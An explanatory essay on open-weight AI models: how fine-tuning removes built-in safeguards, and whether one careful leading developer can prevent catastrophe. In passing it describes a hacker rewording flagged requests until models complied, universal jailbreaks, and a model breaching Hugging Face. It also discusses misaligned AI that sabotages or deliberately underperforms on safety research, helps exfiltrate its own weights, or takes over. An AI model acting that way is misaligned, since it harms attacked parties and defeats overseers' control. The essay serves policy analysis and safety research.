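# Open-weight capability lag, safeguard removal and the limits of relying on one careful AI developer

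## Open-weight models, safeguards and the idea of relying on a careful leader

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, usually a chat application or an API. This difference matters for AI safety because some plans for avoiding a catastrophe depend on how a single company, the one with the most capable systems, behaves. So far that company has been a closed developer, but open-weight models of similar ability follow some months later, and no one centrally supervises their use.

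### What weights are and what publishing them changes

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a very long series of calculations on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The finished weights are stored in a file that costs very little to copy by comparison, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

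Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of model openness. At the closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use. Next come models that people can use through an application, then models that other software can call through an API, then models that customers can adapt through an API without holding the weights. All of these count as closed. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight. A few projects go further and publish the training data and code as well. People often call every downloadable model "open source", but most developers keep their data and training code private, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. For risk, the weights are what matter, since they are enough to put the model to a new purpose.

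Licences do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because they deter only people who care about being sued. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence terms explicitly prohibited this.

Developers still have good reasons to publish model weights. An organisation with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending anything to the provider. The provider cannot change or retire the model while someone depends on it. Researchers can study the model's internals, which an API does not allow, and after DeepSeek released R1, independent groups could do safety research on a system close to the best then available. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose, and it cannot stop them.

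### Why nobody can undo a release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies.

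A hosting site can delete its copy of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can still get the model from anyone who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. Some releases never depended on a host. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another. Flaws are also harder to fix once people have their own copies. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw once for every user, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

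Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework together, so this concern does not come only from developers of closed models. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer planning an open release should set its warning thresholds more conservatively than it would for the same model behind an API, because it must take all its precautions before release.

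Weights can also be stolen. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have much the same freedom as the user of an open model, and the stolen model would be more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that the industry's security would stop the most capable attackers.

### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, separates two layers of protection against harmful use. Model-level safeguards are part of the model itself and consist mostly of refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model, late in development, to decline harmful requests. A developer could also try to make the model forget a dangerous skill, but Shah and colleagues say this has "remained elusive technically". System-level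 safeguards are what the developer runs around the model. They include software that scores each exchange for signs of harm, staff who audit suspicious cases, limits on who may use the riskier abilities, and bans for people who abuse the service. A closed developer uses both layers so that one may catch what the other misses.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over access to the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, monitoring, filtering and user bans all require that control.

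| Safeguard | Level | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model | Travels with the weights, but a user can train it away |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Model | Travels with the weights; a user has to teach the model what it never learned |
| Filters on requests and answers | System | The developer can supply them, but a user can switch them off |
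| Monitoring for abuse | System | The developer loses it |
| Identity checks and account bans | System | The developer loses them |
| Corrections and withdrawal | System | Reach only those who choose to update or delete their copy |

Filters still have some value for open-weight models. A firm that builds a customer service tool on one will probably want them, and a firm that hosts one for paying customers can monitor those customers much as a closed developer would. Operators can therefore add system-level protection after a model is published, but someone who means harm will leave it out. The only remaining obstacle is then whatever the developer built into the weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists arbitrary tampering with open models among the basic difficulties of managing their risks.

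### Fine-tuning

The usual way to tamper with a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. The person doing it collects sample requests with the answers they want, then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the model's answers closer to those. Because the model already has language and general knowledge from its original training, fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the developer spent. Most uses are ordinary, such as adapting models to work in minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. But refusal training is itself a late round of this kind of adjustment, and a further round can push the model back toward complying with requests it was trained to refuse.

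Safeguard removal means changing an open-weight model so that its model-level safeguards stop working. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make removal burdensome. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets has also weakened safety training unintentionally. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest models takes serious computing power and skill, so at the frontier the danger lies mainly with well-resourced groups. This reduces the risk only somewhat, because one group that removes the safeguards can share the altered model with everyone else.

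### Misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues classify the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user directs the model to do harm that the developer did not want, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power grid. In misalignment, the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that withstand human checking, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

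Misuse and misalignment call for different defences. Refusal training guards against malicious users, but a model with aims of its own could cause harm without one. Google DeepMind's plan for misalignment is first to train the model under better oversight and then, in case that fails, to treat it like an untrusted employee, with restricted access and constant monitoring. These restrictions are system-level safeguards, so once a model's weights are published, they are in place only if the person running a copy sets them up, and even a well-meaning operator might not.

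Most studies of safeguard removal measure misuse. Casper and colleagues describe tampering tests as a way to examine misuse threats, and the Singapore Consensus recommends estimating the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. A typical experiment removes a model's refusals and then measures how much it helps with a dangerous task. Such experiments show a good deal about what an attacker would gain but little about whether the altered model would act on aims of its own. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That describes the evidence fairly, but it is weak reassurance because researchers have mostly studied misuse. The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights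 out of the company.

### The three premises of a leader-only strategy

A leader-only strategy is a plan that needs only the leading developer to behave carefully. Such a plan works if three things are true.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at the leader.
2. The leader's head start is long enough to turn into protection.
3. That protection also works against models the leader does not control.

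All three have to hold separately for misuse and for misalignment, since a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

The easiest of these to believe is that dangerous capabilities appear first at the leader. The most capable models in AISI's hacking evaluations, which go back to 2023, have always been closed. But several competing companies make closed models, and the strategy needs the careful one to be ahead. The lag is how long the best open-weight models take to match the ability of the best closed models, while the lead is how far ahead in time the leading developer is of a particular rival. Its lead over its nearest closed rival could be much shorter than the lag.

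The lag limits how long the leader has before a model of the same ability is available to people whom no developer supervises. Estimates depend on the method: the lag was four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests in mid-2026, and under a year on the general benchmarks that Bengio and colleagues cite. Whether that is enough time depends on what has to be done. A software company can fix a known flaw in a few weeks, while stockpiling vaccines or replacing old equipment in hospitals could take years. The leader could also use the time for safety research. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is president of the AI developer Anthropic, suggests that a lead of several months could allow "huge amounts of automated alignment research", meaning that the leader's own systems would do much of the work of making later systems safe.

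Safeguard removal affects whether a careful leader's safety work can protect people from models the leader does not control. The leader's refusal training, monitors and account bans protect people only from its own model. If safety training were permanent, the leader could publish a good method, other developers could adopt it, and every downloaded copy would keep the protection. If users can remove the training, the method helps only with people who leave it in place. The strategy can still work, because a repaired computer network resists an attacker whichever model the attacker uses, but nearly all of the protection then has to come from defences outside the models.

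People disagree about whether one careful leader is enough. Some think it is, because the leader will meet each danger first and can use its months in front to warn and prepare everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes this argument about the threat of an AI takeover. Others think every developer able to build such systems must be careful, since, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the leader does and wants society to prepare in the meantime. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation adaptation. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes using the "adaptation buffer" for it, the period between a capability's first appearance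 and its wide availability.

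## The case that a careful leader is enough

The leader-only view has three versions, which differ in how the leader uses its time ahead. It could use its first very capable system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. It could spend the time on safety research, with AI systems doing most of the work. Or it could equip governments and other defenders before followers catch up. Most of the writers who developed these ideas doubt that a careful leader would be enough on its own, and a few now back plans that bind every developer. Their texts are still the best sources on what a leader would have to do, and how quickly.

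### Time needed and time available

All three versions rest on one comparison. Let T be the time needed to put protection in place. Let L be the lead at the dangerous level, meaning the period between the day the leader first has a system capable of a given catastrophe and the day the first careless follower has one. A leader-only strategy can succeed only if

T < L

Both quantities are easy to misjudge. A leader may be a year ahead on general tests but only two months ahead in the one skill that matters, in which case only the two months count. A careful rival just behind the leader does not shorten L, but an open-weight model of the same ability ends L on the day of its release, because some of its users will be careless. T starts when the leader has the capability, even if nobody has noticed, so slow testing uses up the lead. T excludes work the leader finished beforehand.

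In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supposes that designing and testing a way to control an advanced AI takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. In slides from January 2017, he guesses that the leader's gap over its nearest follower would be perhaps a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and zero if they share everything. A leader two years ahead could do the six months of work and still be eighteen months ahead. A leader three months ahead would lose its lead halfway through. Bostrom adds that the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. At the lag of four to seven months already given for hacking, a leader might or might not finish a six-month task before losing its lead.

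### Stopping others from building dangerous systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the gap to close even if the leader holds back. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses this to argue for the most drastic version of the strategy, in which the leader uses its system to prevent others from building theirs. Because GPUs, the chips that train AI models, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he predicts that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. He argues that an agreement among the big developers to hold back would only postpone that date. Building something weak and harmless would not help either, because it would not stop Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later.

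Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will still make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising would qualify, as would scanning human researchers' brains and running the copies fast enough to give them decades to work on the problem, but curing cancer would not. Yudkowsky's own example is to "burn all GPUs", which he says he does not advocate but offers as a rough measure of the power required. He thinks no gentler act would work, because any system able to stop every other project would be too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

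In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with such an advantage could form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In a 2017 paper, he considered a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer in a close race could not use the safe AI without falling behind, but a frontrunner with a large enough lead could use it for a while, and in that time bring about enough global coordination to keep the less desirable systems from ever being launched.

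On Yudkowsky's figures, L is six months if the nearest reckless follower is a large company and about a year if it is an open-source group. The leader must make a very powerful system safe and complete the act within that time, and the safety work takes up most of T. In this version, followers need not agree to anything or be careful, as long as they are still behind when the leader acts. If the act succeeds, the later spread of open models does not matter either, because nobody can then build or run a dangerous one, and weaker models can circulate as freely as before. That holds only while the effects last, and Arbital's own example of preventing hostile superintelligences would, "in the nice case", be temporary.

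Yudkowsky says he would accept a system that carried out a pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and he thinks present methods are nowhere near achieving that. His essay supports the claim that a leader would need to carry out a task this large, but gives little reason to think that one could.

A single project is also unlikely to get so far ahead. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book led by Grace (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive, equivalent to $10 trillion, would still have only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought a decisive advantage likely only if capabilities jumped quickly and took most people by surprise. AI companies are much bigger now, and one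 spending $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold increase to reach $10 trillion. But its rivals would be growing too, and they could band together against it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, rejects the claim that a leading project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined to gain such an advantage. The project could read what others publish while keeping its own results secret. If AI is speeding up research, a lead of a few months could also contain what used to be years of progress. A decisive advantage is therefore conceivable without a sudden jump, although it depends on secrecy that a leader might not manage to keep.

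The more serious objection is that preventive action may itself be catastrophic. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a case in which the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If both governments believe that the winner will dominate, China has a strong reason to take drastic action first, such as attacking American data centres. The United States would then lose its lead before it could use it. Secrecy might prevent this, but a government that discovered a secret project would have even more reason to be alarmed.

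A company that forcibly shut down every other AI project would also lack legitimacy, because no electorate or government had given it that power. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the intention alone does damage, because laboratories and armed forces will react to an institution that is willing to do this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody has found a weak act that would be enough. He still wants humanity to make a large change of course, but through many institutions acting together, and he admits that this requires solving many coordination problems, which humanity may fail to do. Yudkowsky replies that there is too little time, because followers will not wait for the negotiations to finish. Bostrom partly answers the legitimacy problem by arguing that a singleton need not be a dictatorship and could express the wishes of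 many people. A legitimate result is therefore possible in principle, but this does not explain how a company acting alone, with a few months to spare, would achieve one.

Human leaders may also choose not to use their lead to dominate others. The United States did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to dominate the world, though the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to strike the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that Bostrom thinks many of the things that hold people back, such as reluctance to risk everything on a 50-50 bet, would not restrain an AI. They would presumably restrain a careful company, which is the kind of leader the strategy depends on.

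### Spending the lead on safety research

A leader that rules out a forcible act can still use its time ahead to learn how to make powerful systems safe. *The Checklist* (2024) is a working list of what this would take. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it for Anthropic or "another similarly positioned AI developer". He divides the future into three chapters. In the first, the developer prepares, partly by staying close enough to the frontier to have the best systems to work with. The second begins roughly when AI could replace a person in any job done remotely, including AI research. The developer then uses its own systems to work on safety. Before this chapter ends, Bowman writes, the developer needs a complete solution to the core problems of alignment, or to something nearly as hard that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. In the third, systems are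 broadly superhuman, and he expects governments to have taken over most of the important decisions.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why AI has to do so much of the safety work. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, safe access to capable AI speeds up alignment research, improves risk measurement and strengthens people's ability to restrain development. If only the first loop gets going, capabilities outgrow anyone's ability to control them, because researchers working at human speed could not keep up.

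Carlsmith sees the best opportunity in what he calls the "sweet spot", a range in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions around them. The plan is to reach this range, stay in it as long as possible and do a great deal of safety work. A pause at this point achieves more than an earlier pause of the same length because researchers have better AI to help them. Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers timing from the standpoint of people already alive. In its models, it is often best to follow a similar sequence, moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

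If safety work would take human researchers W years and AI makes it s times faster, the work takes T = W/s years. The leader can finish it within a lead of L years only if W is less than s times L. For example, three years of human research fits into a six-month lead only if AI speeds it up more than sixfold. The overall speed-up would be lower than a headline figure for coding, because some experiments need scarce computing power and some steps cannot start until others finish.

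People disagree widely about W. In the playbook described earlier, Karnofsky thought a lead of several months could be worth a great deal. The writer of a reply to *The Checklist* wants much more: over three years between the first AI systems good enough to replace top human experts and any pressure to build substantially smarter ones. The same writer would plan for a delay of perhaps five years or more before systems far beyond human ability. No measured lag of open models is close to that. The writer also faults Bowman for giving no clear exit plan, and warns that the developer needs protection against the best-resourced state hackers as soon as AI greatly accelerates research, which is earlier than *The Checklist* seems to assume. A theft of the weights at that point would cut L to almost nothing.

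This version depends on what followers do, because they keep advancing while the leader waits in the sweet spot, and one of them could pass through it to a system that can overpower people. So the leader has to finish its research early, then either get followers to adopt its methods or use its AI to make the world harder to attack. Carlsmith's examples of the second option include using AI to prove that important software is secure and to watch for AI systems operating without permission. He thinks many small improvements like these, made by many people, might together have the same effect as a pivotal act. The spread of open models matters even if the research succeeds, because other developers can ignore a perfect alignment method and users of open models can undo it with further training.

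The obvious objection is that researchers may not be able to trust the AI systems doing the research. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* warns that misaligned models might sabotage the work or do it badly on purpose, and that a developer that failed to notice would build its next system on the results. MIRI's leadership, as Carlsmith understands it, concludes that AI cannot safely help until enhanced human researchers have made radical progress, which would probably take a sustained global pause. Anthropic's reply is to expect errors and build in many independent checks, so that the developer retrains when an audit finds misalignment. Carlsmith replies that refusing AI help means giving up the strongest tool available before anyone has seriously tried it. Both replies have some force, but each extra round of auditing and retraining that makes this version safer also slows it down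 by adding to T.

How long the leader can wait also depends on politics. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a range of plans from A to D, ordered by how much political will there is for safety. In Plan A, a strong, enforced international agreement slows development. In Plan D, roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures in place. His tentative estimates, summarised in *The current bottleneck is political will*, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7 per cent under Plan A and about 45 per cent under Plan D. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) describes what a responsible frontier company should ideally focus on under Plan C, which falls between Plans A and D.

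These are one person's guesses, but the plan that relies least on a single company has the lowest estimated risk. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have since followed that logic. According to Tremlett (2026) in *AI 2040*, both helped write a proposal, also called Plan A, for a verified deal between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes one of its principles as letting several companies in several countries reach comparable ability so that no project builds an overwhelming lead.

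### Arming defenders before followers catch up

The remaining version of the case gives the leader a more modest job. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes what he calls the deployment problem. A developer close to very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by hurrying, but going slowly could let a less careful rival cause one. Even if its own systems are powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else's. Part of Karnofsky's answer is to release systems promptly once they are safe, so that they help guard against the dangerous ones that others build. The leader can also warn others about hazards it has found and help governments watch for projects that are about to go wrong.

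In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why the leader should be able to warn others. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. This lets more people afford to reach that level each year (the access effect) and gives everyone, including the biggest spender, more ability for the same money (the performance effect). Capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest spenders tend to reach new ones first, so they are the first who can test for dangers and tell others.

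A simple calculation shows how higher spending produces a lead. Suppose the cost of training a model with a given ability falls to a third each year, and the leader spends nine times as much as a follower. The follower can then afford to train a model as capable as today's leading one in two years, or in one year if the leader spends only three times as much. The calculation assumes that both have the same algorithms and that neither changes its budget, which is rarely true. It also covers only developers who train their own models, not people who download one that a well-funded follower has published.

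Here T is the time the slowest essential defence takes, so a lead of several months could be enough for patching software but far too short for stockpiling vaccines. This version requires nothing of followers except that they arrive late. Open models still matter, because a release sets the date by which defenders must be ready, and anyone who has not finished is exposed from then on. A defence that holds against this year's models may fail against next year's, so the leader has to be early with each new capability. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026 was a practical trial of the idea in computer security.

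Some dangers may have no workable defence. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom imagines a mature biotechnology in which engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting the world against it is prohibitively expensive. In his slides, he generalises this as the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology any small, reasonably competent group could destroy the world. If that is right for a given capability, T has no finite value, and even a leader who was years ahead would only delay the disaster.

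Carlsmith's essay suggests in reply that AI can improve defence as well as attack. He mentions cheap and rapid tests for disease, better vaccine production and a kind of ultraviolet light called far-UVC, and thinks that AI able to verify enough code could change computer security altogether. This is a good reason not to assume the worst about every danger, but several of these measures involve factories, buildings and regulators, which an AI research team cannot speed up by itself. The reply also doesn't cover dangers for which no defence exists. Bostrom thinks the world would need robust global coordination for those, and that this may be easier to reach while few actors have advanced AI. A leader could use its months in front to press for such an arrangement, but the protection would then depend on other developers keeping to it. Similarly, Karnofsky's playbook counts successful but careful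 AI projects as one of four kinds of useful work, alongside alignment research, information security, and standards and monitoring that apply to other developers as well.

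## The case that every capable developer must be careful

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe doubt that one careful company could prevent it, because a careless rival could cause the same disaster a few months later. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In a 1983 paper, Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so one lazy builder floods everyone. He contrasted this with a best-shot problem, in which several batteries fire at an incoming missile and the city survives if the best of them hits it. Relying on one careful developer treats AI safety as a best-shot problem, but critics of that strategy think AI safety is closer to a weakest-link problem.

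### The weakest-link argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Followers eventually reach the level of ability at which a catastrophe is possible.
2. Their models have weaker safeguards, or safeguards that users can remove.
3. One bad release, or one badly aligned system, is enough to cause the catastrophe.
4. The leader's care therefore only delays the harm.

A simple formula shows how little the leader's own conduct might matter. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i's systems cause a catastrophe in some period, and suppose that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

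P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose pᵢ is 1 per cent for the leader and 10 per cent for each of four followers. P is then about 35 per cent, and it would fall only to about 34 per cent if the leader removed its own risk entirely. P can never be lower than the least careful developer's pᵢ.

These numbers are invented. Real companies copy one another's methods and mistakes, so their chances of failure are not independent. The formula also assumes that the leader's work does not reduce the risk from followers, which defenders of the leader-only view deny.

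### Followers and their safeguards

Few people doubt that followers will reach the dangerous level of ability. That level is fixed, so a widening lead would delay them but not stop them. People do disagree about timing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Others told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips to compete at the frontier.

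Safeguards on open models can be weak even before anyone removes them. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it had helped to write the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2025, that Meta had released its most advanced models with open weights and no public assessment against its own safety framework.

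Closed models are less secure than this contrast suggests. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals across many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of limited skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and the model complied.

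Uren's explanation is that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same without knowledge of the user's intent. So for ordinary hacking, careful and careless developers differ less than assumed in the argument. The closed developer's remaining advantage is that it can fix the jailbreak or ban the account afterwards.

### Whether one bad system is enough

Publishing weights gives everyone the model at once, but how much harm follows depends on the type of danger. Harm from hacking mostly accumulates. The hacker in Uren's case did serious damage, but a catastrophe would take a great many such people or a much stronger model. A pathogen spreads by itself, so one success could be enough for a catastrophe. A badly aligned system would have to evade correction and then defeat people and every other AI system, so its chances depend on which other systems are running.

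Critch, whose objection to pivotal acts came up earlier, thinks disaster could happen without any single bad system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies gradually handing their management to AI systems that do roughly what each company wants. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Eventually the automated firms trade mainly with one another and use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. No company can prevent this by withdrawing, because others would take its place. Critch doesn't estimate how likely this is, but if he is right, careful training by every developer would not be enough. They would also need some way to limit how they compete.

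Defenders of the leader-only view can accept most of this and still argue that the leader's care does more than delay the harm. By the time a follower's dangerous system arrives, stronger and well-aligned systems may already be in wide use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects carefully built AI to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If defences stop a share d of the catastrophes that followers would otherwise cause, each follower's chance of causing one falls from p to (1 − d)p in the formula. If d is 80 per cent, the chance for each of the four followers falls from 10 to 2 per cent, and P falls from about 35 to about 9 per cent, even though no follower has become more careful.

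The main disagreement is over how large d would be in practice. One incident from 2026 offers evidence for both sides. An unreleased model from OpenAI, a leading developer, breached the systems of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, a follower's open model, to help defend itself and contain the damage. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

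A careful leader also restricts its strongest systems, so most defenders may not have them when the follower releases its model. A security researcher told Axios that limits on access to the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

The reply works best against a takeover by a follower's system. If that system tried to copy itself or steal computing power, stronger systems could be watching for it, provided that they were aligned and stayed ahead of each new arrival. The reply works much less well for engineered pandemics, because defences against them take a long time to build. So the weakest-link argument is strongest for misuse that takes few resources and is slow to defend against.

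### What the leading companies say about acting alone

The leading companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each will handle dangerous capabilities, partly reflect the weakest-link argument. In April 2025, OpenAI announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which added a provision for what happens if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and "still keep safeguards at a ...". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

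Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" and a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity about version 3.0 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic "might revise away key commitments" if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He thought readers had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself more tightly than it was.

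Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, that Google DeepMind acknowledges its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the AI industry adopts them broadly.

Provisions like these are reasonable if the weakest-link argument is right, because a company achieves little by giving up revenue if a rival causes the disaster anyway. But the provisions could also bring about the outcome the companies fear. If each company may relax its safeguards when it judges a rival to be careless, the least careful company can lower everyone's standards in addition to creating risk itself. OpenAI's provision limits this by requiring its safeguards to remain more protective than the rival's, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met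 the conditions.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI have mixed views on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Their *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more critical of the companies' frameworks as a group. Its assessors found that they "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

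Amodei has a more hopeful account of how companies influence one another, which he calls the Race to the Top. A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies soon take more interest in it. This works on companies that compete for the same researchers, but it would have much less effect on a developer in another country, and none on a person who downloads a model to strip out its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the strategy also speeds up the race to superintelligence, while the standard at the "top" remains "woefully inadequate".

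### The 2026 proposals and whom they would bind

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It also warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for setting the pace of the whole frontier, but does not propose a particular limit.

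Amodei followed in September with a plan for evaluators inside companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on pace, and talks with China. His November essay added an outline for legislation. Its best-known element is a "speed limit", a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh's follow-up, *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), sets out the rest of the plan. Government could block internal training runs as well as releases, and a qualified agency would stop models that crossed capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

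*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, directly addresses the pace of development.

Each of these measures gives an authority power over a company, so the measure's reach depends on where the company is and when the authority acts. An American regulator could stop an American developer from publishing weights, but it would have little control over weights that were already public or hosted on a foreign site.

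| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely hold over open-weight models | Likely hold over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | An international effort to develop tools for pacing | None until governments turn the tools into rules | Depends on which governments join |
| Amodei's November plan | Testing, a waiting period and power to block training | Could stop a dangerous model before anyone has the weights | Only where other countries pass similar laws |
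| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and limits on capability growth | Could block an American release but not undo it | Little, because evaluators need access to the company |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Strong for American developers, who would need approval before publishing | Little beyond American firms that host or sell the model |
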